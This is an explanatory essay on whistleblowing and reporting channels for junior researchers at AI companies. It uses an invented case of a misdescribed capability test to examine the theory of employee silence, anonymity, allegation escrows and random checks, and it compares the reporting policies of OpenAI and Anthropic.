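# Confidential and independent channels for junior AI researchers to raise safety concerns

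## What the channels are and who needs them

People who work inside an organisation often notice its problems first, and most large employers offer them some way to report those problems, such as talking to a manager, calling a hotline or contacting a board committee. At an AI company, the problem may be a risk that a model poses to people outside the company. For example, a test may have missed a dangerous ability, or the company may have released a model before finishing its checks. Internal channels lead to someone inside the employer, while external channels lead to a regulator, an attorney general or a legislator. Advisers are neither, because they help a person decide what to do but have no power over the matter.

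These channels became a public issue in AI in June 2024, when current and former staff of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) published an open letter claiming a "right to warn". The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators, a suitable independent organisation and the public, and to give them an anonymous way to do so (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

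### Who counts as junior

A junior researcher is a research employee, intern, fellow, contractor or doctoral student whose pay, references or next job depend on people above them. This dependence matters more than age or experience. A contractor with ten years in the field can be junior if one manager decides whether their contract continues.

A manager's review affects a junior researcher's pay and, for an intern or fellow, whether they are offered a job afterward. Equity often vests over several years, and someone who leaves early usually forfeits the unvested part. A researcher on an employer-sponsored visa may have to leave the country if the job ends. The few people who can vouch for a newcomer's work are often the same people a complaint would embarrass. Retaliation, meaning harm done to someone for raising a concern, can therefore hurt even when it is as small as a lukewarm reference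 or being dropped from a meeting.

Junior staff also see little of what happens above them. *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, a post by the writer behind AI Lab Watch, goes further and argues that AI companies' own staff end up misinformed, because the companies do so much that bears on safety and have such strong incentives to mislead, even in internal communications. That is one critic's judgement, but even without any deception, a first-year researcher may know her own team's results and nothing about how executives weighed them. She may then suspect a cover-up when the question has been settled, or fail to recognize a real one.

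Most channels' rules don't mention seniority, so a junior researcher uses the same hotline as a vice-president, with less to fall back on. The type of contract can matter, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing whistleblower protections cover all of an organisation's employees, and treated the position of contractors as a central open question for AI. It said that wider coverage would improve accountability but might require developers to build extra reporting channels. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* favours wider coverage that would include subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

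### An invented example

The following case is invented. A first-year researcher at a frontier AI company works on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. The company releases a model and publishes a release report, and she finds that its description of one test doesn't match what she saw. According to the report, the model had a full set of software tools and many attempts at each task, but the logs show that it had no tools and only a few attempts. A model that fails the weaker test might pass the stronger one, so the published result may understate what the model can do.

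Her manager signed the release report. Four people know the details, and she is one of them.

She doesn't know what caused the mismatch. Perhaps another team ran the full version later, or someone copied the paragraph from the previous release. Perhaps somebody wanted the result to look better than it was.

### Safety concerns and misconduct

Her discovery gives her two complaints. The first is that the weaker test was not good enough to support a release. This is a safety concern, a judgement about risk on which competent colleagues may disagree and which may involve no breach of any law. The second is that the release report misdescribes what the team did. If someone did that knowingly, it may be misconduct, meaning a breach of a statute, a contract or the company's own policy. Checking the logs can largely resolve the second complaint but not the first, because people who agree on every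 number in them can still disagree about how much testing is enough.

Most reporting systems were designed to deal with misconduct. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the companies it covers to provide for anonymous reporting, which Congress intended for complaints about accounting and auditing. Legal protections have a similar focus. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing, and they note that many existing protections concentrate on violations of the law. They give the example of a company that releases a model without following its published safety policy, which creates a risk but may not break any law. The signatories of the 2024 letter had already objected that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many AI risks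 were still unregulated. California has since closed part of that gap with a law on frontier developers, but an honest dispute over the strength of a test still fits badly into a reporting system designed for rule violations.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the country's reactors, gives its own staff a separate procedure for disputes of this kind. Under its directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023), an employee or contractor who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position first talks to a supervisor. If that fails, they can file a formal opinion. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews it, and a senior manager decides and gives reasons. The person can then appeal. Fraud and misconduct, including reprisals against people who file, go to the Inspector General. The target is 135 business days (roughly six months) for a first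 decision and another 77 for an appeal, and an AI company might have replaced the disputed model by then.

For concerns about the nuclear industry, the NRC uses a broader category, the allegation, which it defines as an unverified assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy". An allegation can be about a safety problem or discrimination against a worker. Any NRC employee who receives one must promptly pass it to a coordinator. This seems kinder to a junior person, who may not know which kind of problem she has found and can leave the recipient to classify it.

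### Advice, reports and investigations

A researcher can seek advice to help judge a concern, and the employer need never learn of the conversation. Reporting the concern means telling someone with the power or duty to act on it. In an investigation, that person or someone they appoint gathers documents, interviews witnesses and reaches a finding. More people learn of the concern at each step, and a report is hard to take back.

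The distinction between seeking advice and reporting a concern also matters legally. The law forbids retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, recipient and maker meet certain legal conditions. A researcher who has only asked an outside expert for an opinion may not have made one.

### Confidential, anonymous and privileged communication

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who made it. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* points out that people often confuse the two. CIRAS, a British service that has taken confidential reports on health and safety since 1996, refuses anonymous ones. Its *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains that analysts couldn't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions or tell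 them how the company responded.

Technology has weakened that argument. Protect's *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice* mentions systems through which an employer and an anonymous reporter can write to each other. But some organisations still warn that they may be unable to give anonymous reporters the same protection as other reporters, because no documents link the worker to the disclosure, according to Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*. A researcher who loses her job after reporting anonymously may first have to prove that she made the report.

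Neither method protects a person who can be identified from the facts of the concern. Transparency International warns that the nature of a disclosure can allow others to trace it. CIRAS tries to prevent this by leaving out any detail that might identify someone when it passes a concern to a company, according to its *Keeping it confidential*. That would be difficult in the invented case, because the concern consists of the details of the test, and the manager who reads them has only three colleagues to suspect.

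Legal privilege is stronger than either because it is a rule of law, while confidentiality is usually a promise. When someone consults a lawyer to get legal advice, courts generally cannot force the lawyer or the client to disclose what they said. There are exceptions, such as advice sought to commit a crime. The privilege belongs to the client, and a company's in-house lawyer acts for the company. What a researcher tells that lawyer may well be privileged, but the company decides whether to disclose it.

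### The routes in order of distance

The most immediate channel is a colleague or manager. A colleague can check the reasoning and may know a missing fact. A manager can order a new test or correct a document. Neither has to keep the conversation secret unless they have promised to, and many employers require managers to pass certain complaints on. The researcher in the example could talk to someone else who knows about the test, the manager who signed, or that manager's superior.

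The compliance office is responsible for making sure the company follows the law and its own policies. Staff can contact it directly or through a phone or web hotline, which an outside firm often runs. Compliance officers can open an investigation, collect records and recommend discipline. They normally limit who learns the reporter's name, but they work for the employer and may have to share it with investigators or a court.

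A board committee is a small group of the directors who oversee a company's executives. It can question the executives, commission an outside review and, where it has the authority, delay a release. Its members owe their duties to the company, so a researcher can count on confidentiality only as far as company policy promises it. Staff also write to boards publicly, as three dismissed OpenAI researchers did in October 2026 with an open letter to the company's board and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

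An ombudsperson is an impartial officer outside the line of management who hears concerns informally. Under the current standards of the International Ombuds Association, which IOA (2026) published alongside a proposed revision, an ombudsperson conducts no formal investigations and keeps no permanent records of confidential information. Telling an ombudsperson about a problem does not put the company on formal notice of it. The ombudsperson can raise the matter with others if the person who reported it agrees, or without that agreement if the person's identity can be protected. Some employers also have a confidential adviser, or confidential counsellor, who hears concerns in private and explains the options without investigating.

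An ombudsperson may disclose what a visitor said if silence could result in an imminent risk of serious harm. Doctoral students will find the same exception in university rules such as UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*. It is unclear how the exception applies to AI. A model that might help a stranger attack a hospital's computers next year poses a serious risk, but perhaps not an imminent one, and the ombudsperson decides whether it qualifies. It is also uncertain how courts would treat a promise of confidentiality. IOA reported that in February 2026 the American Bar Association urged US states to enact a model law on ombuds practice, which suggests that the profession still wants firmer legal backing for its promises. IOA's *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* (2020) also cautions that some American compliance officers are called "ombudsman" but do not follow these standards.

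Outside the company, a researcher can consult independent advisers, such as a lawyer or a technical expert, whom the employer doesn't control and who leave the decision to her. A lawyer can explain her rights, write to the company and represent her, all under privilege. In Britain, the charity Protect offers workers free and confidential legal advice (*Impact Report 2025*, 2026). Lawyers may not understand the technology, though, and AIWI's *Contact Hub* says that most organisations supporting whistleblowers have no AI expertise of their own.

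The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that tries to fill this gap. Its service *Third Opinion* lets someone at a frontier company put a question to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The experts must first commit to confidentiality, according to the launch post, *Launching Third Opinion*. The researcher in the example might ask how much results on such tests usually change when a model has no tools and few attempts, without naming the model or the company. The answer could calm or alarm her, but it could not correct the release report. If she remained worried, AIWI would help her find "legally privileged" organisations to advise and represent her. Because that help comes after the exchange with the experts, the exchange itself seems to rely on anonymity and promises rather than legal privilege.

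A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, within the limits of the law it enforces. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. They can stay anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox, and the officials who receive reports commit to protecting their identities (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Someone in a hurry could mistake this channel for the Commission's separate form for complaints about breaches of the same Act, which requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*). The hypothetical researcher could write to the Commission if her employer's model came under the Act, or to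 an authority in her own country or state. In either case she would have to describe the weak test as a possible breach of law.

The press is the most distant route. A journalist can publish the concern and press the company for an answer, but can't make it change anything. A promise to protect a source binds only the journalist, so the employer can still search its own records. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, both companies replied through spokespeople. Anthropic said that it may slow or hold back releases even when that is costly, and OpenAI said that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its own. When two dozen people describe a widespread worry, each is somewhat harder to identify. The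 first-year researcher could go to a reporter too, but her story would be about a single test, which would probably make her easier to identify.

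## Theory: why junior staff stay silent and what a channel can change

The first-year researcher could raise a concern with her manager, a hotline, a board committee, an outside adviser or a regulator, but she may well tell none of them. Economists and management scholars have tried to explain that kind of choice since 1970. They studied customers, nurses, factory teams and office workers rather than staff at AI companies, and they rarely separated junior from senior staff, so applying their ideas to her is an inference.

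### Four accounts of silence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of a change, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. The encyclopedia article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes the loyal customer as someone who waits for a product to improve instead of buying a rival's. Hirschman also thought that loyalty encourages voice, since people who don't want to leave have more reason to try to put things right.

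Exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, so a senior researcher with offers from two rivals has leverage that an intern on an employer-sponsored visa lacks. But easy exit can reduce the number of complaints, because the people who care most about a problem may be the first to leave. If the first-year researcher quietly took another job, the release report would stay the same and one fewer person at the company would know what was wrong with it.

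This scheme can classify staying and saying nothing only as a form of loyalty, but a frightened employee needn't be loyal. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, two management scholars at New York University, studied this behaviour and called it organisational silence. Their summary, NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, traces it to two beliefs employees tend to hold: that speaking up will bring repercussions and that it won't make a difference. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Junior employees would often approach these supervisors first, yet most of the supervisors apparently didn't feel encouraged to speak either.

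Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) argued in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* that silence can make sense to an employee who expects a manager to react badly, even when it deprives the organisation of a chance to correct an error. Of the 40 full-time employees they interviewed, 85% had kept quiet about some concern, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. These people had held their jobs for four years on average, so most were probably not newcomers.

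In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied teams rather than whole organisations. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as asking for help or admitting a mistake. In her earlier research on hospitals, a nurse in one team said nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" A good hospital-wide policy would therefore not have been enough to make both nurses speak up.

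Edmondson then studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, which includes seeking feedback and talking about errors. This is a correlation in a single company, and talking about one's own error in a team is different from reporting a manager's. She had also expected people to speak more when they believed their team could make good use of what they said, but that belief had no separate association with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety.

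James Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, asked what people believe about speaking to superiors before any particular superior has done anything to them. Across four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, they examined beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. These beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the organisation. A reader's notes on the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), list five of them:

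- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One doesn't go over the boss's head.
- One doesn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

By reporting her concern, the first-year researcher would break nearly all of these rules. Her manager signed the release report, using a hotline would bypass the manager, and she has the logs but cannot explain how the mismatch arose. Whether her manager is actually vindictive hardly matters. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes such rules as beliefs that employees have internalised from dealing with authority over time. A newcomer can therefore arrive already holding them, for instance from working under a doctoral supervisor, and even a company that has never punished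 anyone would have to overcome them.

### Reprisal, embarrassment and futility

These accounts contain three deterrents that often occur together but need different remedies. The first is fear of reprisal. The second is fear of damage to one's image, which Edmondson distinguishes from tangible losses such as a missed promotion. A researcher might be wrong, or might ask a question in front of experts that turns out to have an obvious answer, and this would hurt even if nobody punished her. Anti-retaliation laws don't address this fear, and even a kind manager can't entirely prevent it.

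Being right doesn't remove a junior researcher's fear of reprisal and may increase it, because a correct complaint does more harm to the person who signed the report being challenged.

The third deterrent is the belief that nothing will change. Someone who expects no reprisal or embarrassment may still stay silent if she thinks the company will release the model anyway. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015) reports that this was the third most frequent reason for silence in interviews by Milliken and her colleagues. Edmondson's result is weak evidence against treating futility as a separate deterrent, but she measured people's confidence in their own team. A researcher can think highly of her team and still doubt that executives will delay a launch because of one test.

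### A decision rule

A simple rule puts the three deterrents together. A person reports when

*p* × *V* > *r* × *C* + *w* × *E* + *k*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the report leads to a fix and *V* is what the fix is worth to her. On the right, *r* is the chance of reprisal and *C* is the harm it would do her. *w* is the chance that she is wrong, *E* is the embarrassment if she is, and *k* is the effort of reporting. Strictly, *p* should count only fixes that wouldn't happen without her report. If she expects one of the other three people who know the facts to speak, *p* is lower, and all four may wait for each other.

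The numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts are in weeks of her pay. She would give up 20 weeks' pay to see the release report corrected. Reprisal would be as bad for her as losing 40 weeks' pay, mostly because of time without work and a weaker reference. Being wrong in front of her manager would feel like losing 5, and the effort of speaking up like losing 1. She thinks there is a 40% chance that she has misunderstood something and, if she is right, a one in three chance that her manager will act, so the chance of a fix is 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.20. She puts the chance of reprisal at 0.15.

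The left side is 4. The right side is 9 (6 for reprisal, 2 for embarrassment and 1 for effort), so she stays silent.

A senior colleague with the same evidence might decide differently, even if he is no braver than she is. If reprisal would cost him only 10 weeks' pay because other employers want him, and his standing doubles the chance of a fix to 0.40, he compares a benefit of 8 with costs of 4.5 and speaks up.

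The table compares four ways she might proceed. In two of them, an outside expert has agreed with her, which cuts her chance of being wrong from 0.40 to 0.10 and raises the chance of a fix in proportion. The anonymous hotline reduces the chance of reprisal to 0.05. It also reduces the embarrassment from 5 to 1, because few people would know whose mistake it was. But investigators may find it harder to question her, so the chance of a fix if she is right falls from one in three to one in four.

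| Route | Expected value of a fix | Reprisal | Embarrassment | Effort | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Expert, then manager | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| Anonymous hotline | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Expert, then anonymous hotline | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

On these numbers, she reports only if she has both the expert and the hotline, and even then by a tiny margin. If she put the chance of reprisal through the hotline at 0.07 instead of 0.05, she would stay silent, so a rumour that the hotline leaks could be enough to stop her. The table also leaves out that, if the expert tells her she has misread the logs, she can drop the matter after a little effort, without embarrassing herself in front of anyone who decides her pay.

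The other channels change different terms. A board committee or a regulator has more power than her manager and so may raise the chance of a fix, but being wrong in front of directors or officials is probably worse than being wrong in front of her boss. A lawyer mainly reduces the harm from reprisal by helping her win back pay or a settlement afterward, but using one takes time and perhaps money. An ombudsperson can make reprisal less likely by withholding her name, but the chance of a fix then depends on persuasion. A journalist may bring more pressure than any internal office can, but the employer may respond much more harshly.

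The rule has two serious weaknesses. First, it counts only what a fix is worth to her, while most of the benefit of catching a dangerous model would go to strangers. Reporting can therefore be well worthwhile for society even when it isn't for her. Second, the rule assumes that she weighs up the decision. Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2022) observe that the usual remedies for silence also assume deliberate calculation, and they look instead at taken-for-granted beliefs. If she takes it for granted that you "don't go over the boss's head", a safer hotline won't change her mind, because she never considers using it.

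### How far anonymity protects

If an executive hears that someone has reported the mismatch and knows only that four people had the facts, the executive will think there is a 1 in 4 chance that each of them wrote the report. The manager, who is one of the four and didn't write it, will think the chance is 1 in 3 for each of the other three.

Now suppose the researcher had asked about the missing software tools in a meeting the week before, so the executive thinks she is five times as likely as each of the others to be the reporter. The weights are 5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the executive puts the probability that she is the reporter at 5/8, or about 63%. For the manager, the probability is 5/7, or about 71%.

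The common advice to raise a concern with one's manager first is often good, since the manager may know the missing fact. But someone who follows it gives up much of the protection that an anonymous report would have offered later. If a quieter colleague then used the hotline, she would be the main suspect and might suffer for a report she never made.

She would be harder to identify if more people had been able to read the logs. With 40 such people, the same question in the same meeting would leave her with 5/44 of the suspicion, about 11%. A company could protect reporters by letting more staff see test records, but frontier companies have security reasons for restricting some of those records to a few people. Where the group has to stay small, a channel needs some protection other than hiding the reporter's name.

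### Holding a report until a second one arrives

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed an allegation escrow, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, with instructions to forward it only if at least one other person complains about the same individual. The intermediary shows it to nobody until then, and sends both complaints to the authorities together.

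The design is meant for people who are willing to be the second to complain but not the first. Ayres and Unkovic give two reasons for this reluctance: a lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and she may be unsure whether what happened to her was wrong until she hears that others objected too. These reasons are close to the fears of reprisal and embarrassment in the decision rule. A match should also make a fix more likely, because two accounts written independently are harder to dismiss than one account and a later imitation.

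Ayres and Unkovic tested the idea in a simulation. Nobody had yet built an allegation escrow, so they based their assumptions about its use on typical guesses from an informal group of professors and students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly without an escrow. With one, 5% of those victims would use it instead, as would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have said nothing. In the simulation, the escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor faced an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%.

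That is a modest gain, and about 74% of the complaints in escrow went unmatched, rising to 97% when the intermediary waited for three complaints instead of two. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because it attracted more people who would otherwise have complained directly than people who would have kept silent. It also always benefited a professor who harassed only one student.

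For this reason, they would let anyone who has deposited a complaint turn it into a direct one at any time. They also discuss escrows for workplace whistleblowing. They expect a matched report to be more credible, but think an escrow would probably not end unofficial retribution.

The escrow suits a misdescribed test better than a single act of harassment, because several people saw the same thing. But apart from the manager, only two colleagues could match the researcher's report. In the simulation, about 14% of all victims use the escrow. If each colleague were equally likely to use it, her report would stay unmatched 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86). Whoever decides whether two reports match would also need to understand the subject, since one colleague might write about missing tools and the other about a paragraph copied from an old release.

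Letting people deposit complaints also creates risks for the accused. People may find it safer to deposit a false complaint than to make one openly, or may deposit one to find out whether others exist, and two people can collude. Years later, a manager may have to answer from memory an accusation that someone wrote down at the time. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own accounts, but someone accused of an invented incident would have had no reason to do so. They also warn that investigators who get used to matched complaints may take lone ones less seriously. That would leave a researcher worse off than before if she is the only person on her team who has seen the logs.

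Under the proposal, the escrow would be legally separate from the employer, partly so that the employer can't demand to see unmatched complaints or press the intermediary for other information. Employers have a reason to resist sponsoring an escrow, because a company that sponsors a system in which most complaints lead to no action may look as if it set out to bury them.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) raises a deeper objection to relying on several accusers. In the paper's model, a potential abuser who faces a heavy penalty avoids having many victims, so one person's mistreatment makes another's less likely. Each victim, meanwhile, wants to report only if others will. Reports then depend heavily on what people expect others to do, and they can become almost worthless as evidence of what happened. One remedy the paper proposes is to reduce the punishment.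 The result matters most when testimony is the only evidence, as in many harassment cases. The researcher has logs, so an investigator doesn't need a second witness to learn that the AI model had no tools.

### Checking at random as well

Neither an escrow nor anonymity can help if only one person knows the facts. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) starts from that situation. Its model has a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does and may report it. In the researcher's case, the principal could be a board committee, the agent her manager, and the monitor the researcher herself. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

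Suppose the committee checks a test only when someone reports it. The manager can then infer from any check that the researcher talked. The manager can threaten in advance to punish her if a check takes place, and she can stay safe by staying silent. If she does, no check takes place and the manager never has to carry out the threat, so the threat alone is enough to silence her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal (here, the committee) who responds too readily to reports shuts down communication. The committee has to make its checks weaker evidence that the researcher reported, for example by checking some tests that nobody has reported.

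Suppose that 10% of cases have a report, and that the committee checks all of these plus a random 20% of the rest. Out of 100 cases, it checks the 10 with a report and 18 of the 90 without one. The probability that a given check followed a report is therefore 10/28, or about 0.36. Without the random checks, it would be 1.

This protection can add to the protection of having several suspects. If a check implies a 0.36 chance that one of four people reported, an executive with no other clue assigns each of them a probability of 0.09. For the researcher who spoke up in the meeting, the probability is 0.22 (0.36 × 5/8), compared with 0.63 if the executive knew for certain that a report existed.

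Random checks also weaken a manager's threat to punish a researcher for speaking up. A manager who punishes her after every check will sometimes do so when she has said nothing, so silence no longer keeps her safe. The manager also has to carry out the threat more often, and each time risks losing a good researcher over a routine check.

Random checks give a reporter the least cover when the manager knows that the release report is wrong. Such a manager might expect someone to report the error in perhaps half of similar cases, rather than 10%. With the same rate of random checks, the probability that a check followed a report is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.83. The committee would need to carry out many more random checks to offset this.

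Even at 20%, the extra checks take skilled people away from other work. In the example, the committee carries out 28 checks instead of 10. Some of the extra 18 may find errors that nobody reported, which partly makes up for the time spent. The committee could also make a check less revealing by leaving some reports unchecked. If it acted on only half of them, the probability that a given check was prompted by a report would be 5/23, or about 0.22. But it would be ignoring half of the warnings it received, and staff who noticed would have good reason to think reporting is futile.

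Random and prompted checks also have to look alike. If random checks involve rereading the whole release report but prompted ones involve asking for the tool settings of a single test, the manager can tell them apart. Someone outside the manager's influence must choose the cases and keep the reason for each choice secret, even from the people who carry out the checks. A company that releases only a few models a year would have too few cases if it chose among releases, so it would have to choose among the individual tests behind them.

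## Company documents: how internal reporting works at AI developers

The chances in the researcher's decision rule depend partly on what her employer has promised in writing. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its own safety rules. Neither company has separate terms for junior staff, so the effect on an intern or a first-year researcher mostly has to be inferred. The policies also don't show whether anyone uses the channels or what happens to those who do.

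### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents, an "extended workforce" that other firms employ, and anyone else who provides services to the company. An intern therefore has the same channels as a permanent researcher. OpenAI asks people in the extended workforce to take a concern to their own employer first if it doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. A doctoral student who writes a paper with OpenAI staff but does no work for the company may fall outside the policy. The general definition doesn't mention former staff, although an appendix for the European Union adds them where EU law requires it.

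OpenAI sorts concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, or a risk to workplace health and safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's list of safety concerns includes gaps in pre-launch testing and noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks from its models. But an intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct.

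The mismatch in the release report is misconduct only if somebody did it on purpose, and the first-year researcher doesn't know whether anyone did. OpenAI asks staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure, so she could report the mismatch and leave Compliance to classify it.

If Compliance treats the matter as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a researcher's report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises the researcher an update within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

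Compliance handles safety concerns differently. It discusses the concern with people who know the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, Compliance may leave the decision alone. Otherwise it may take the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets apply to the misconduct process. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review is over.

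This might work well for one of her two complaints. If the executives who approved the release believed the model had a full set of tools, they didn't have the right information, and Compliance has a reason to go back to them. Her other complaint, that the test was too weak to support a release, would do worse, because the review could end if it found that the executives knew how weak the test was and released the model anyway. OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. That is true, but a junior researcher who already thinks reporting is futile may take it as confirmation.

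She can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages. According to OpenAI (2026), in its announcement of the revised policy, the line has been open 24 hours a day since April 2024. Staff can report by voice or in writing, and Compliance can send questions back without learning who they are. OpenAI also states that it cannot use metadata to identify them. She could still be identified, however, because only four people know the facts. Compliance would have to describe the test to an expert, and the expert who knows it best might be her manager. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns a misconduct case, but the section on safety concerns contains no such promise about the experts.

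### A report at Anthropic

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary rules under which it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other illegal acts and misconduct come under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published. AIWI thought research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models could also use the channel, but wanted Anthropic to clarify this.

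To report a possible breach at Anthropic, a person sends an email or uses a hotline from NAVEX, an outside firm. An informal talk does not count as a report. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the hotline's software, so a researcher who reports anonymously and then discusses the matter on the company's chat system could reveal her identity.

By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the RSP. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan. The person reporting can choose another recipient. In the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that the choice will include at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document both the report and the findings.

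Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not the company substantiated them. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell the board promptly and may tell the public. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board. The quarterly updates make it harder for an Anthropic executive to suppress a report, if they give enough detail for a director to ask about it.

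The narrow scope could cause trouble in the invented case. Suppose the misdescribed test measured whether a model could break into computer networks. Anthropic's summary of its commitments, updated in July 2026, lists the RSP's thresholds as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Cyber attacks come under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, through which Anthropic aims to comply with California's law and other regulations. The researcher's evidence might therefore show a breach of that framework but not of the RSP. She could look for the right policy on the company's internal pages, but an outside lawyer or adviser couldn't read an unpublished policy unless she shared it.

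Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026 and now sets out its plans for security, alignment and safeguards in roadmaps, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Missing a goal is presumably not noncompliance, so the more of its safety plans a company writes as goals, the fewer breaches staff can report through this channel.

Anthropic also has an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using its services to do harm, and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The complaint that a test was too weak would probably belong in the forum, but Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

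Anthropic has a rule that could help with the problem of small groups. The company shares the full text of its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, with at least 200 employees, and tells them they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. If one of 200 people raised a concern and there were no other clues, the chance that it was any particular person would be 0.5%. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. It reduced the number because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. A junior researcher may not be among the employees who receive the full text. Even if she is, the rule protects her only when the problem is visible in the Risk Report, and in the invented case it is visible only in the logs.

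### Why the companies prefer ordinary discussion

OpenAI recommends that staff first raise safety concerns in research meetings, product reviews and launch discussions, because judging a concern can require a lot of context. When its research leaders defended the dismissal of the three safety researchers in October 2026, they wrote that debates about safety happen at OpenAI every day and are often highly critical, according to Financial Express.

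The argument about context is a good one, because a colleague could tell the researcher in five minutes if another team had later run the full version of the test. A compliance officer would have to ask the same colleague, and might not understand the answer. Ordinary discussion is also quick, which matters if the model is due for release next week.

Raising a concern in a meeting has drawbacks for a junior researcher, though. She becomes the main suspect if someone uses the hotline later, and nobody has a duty to acknowledge her remark, answer it by a certain date or record it for the board. A senior researcher who gets no answer can raise it again next month, but an intern may have left by then. A dated message asking how the test was set up would at least leave a record, without accusing anyone.

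Talking privately to a manager may also be less private than a researcher expects. OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly, so her manager could report the concern even if she hadn't chosen to. But her protection is clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which seems to include concerns raised in a meeting. Anthropic promises in its RSP to protect "reporters", which may not include someone who has only talked informally.

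### Whether the recipient has a stake in the answer

The table compares the three formal processes.

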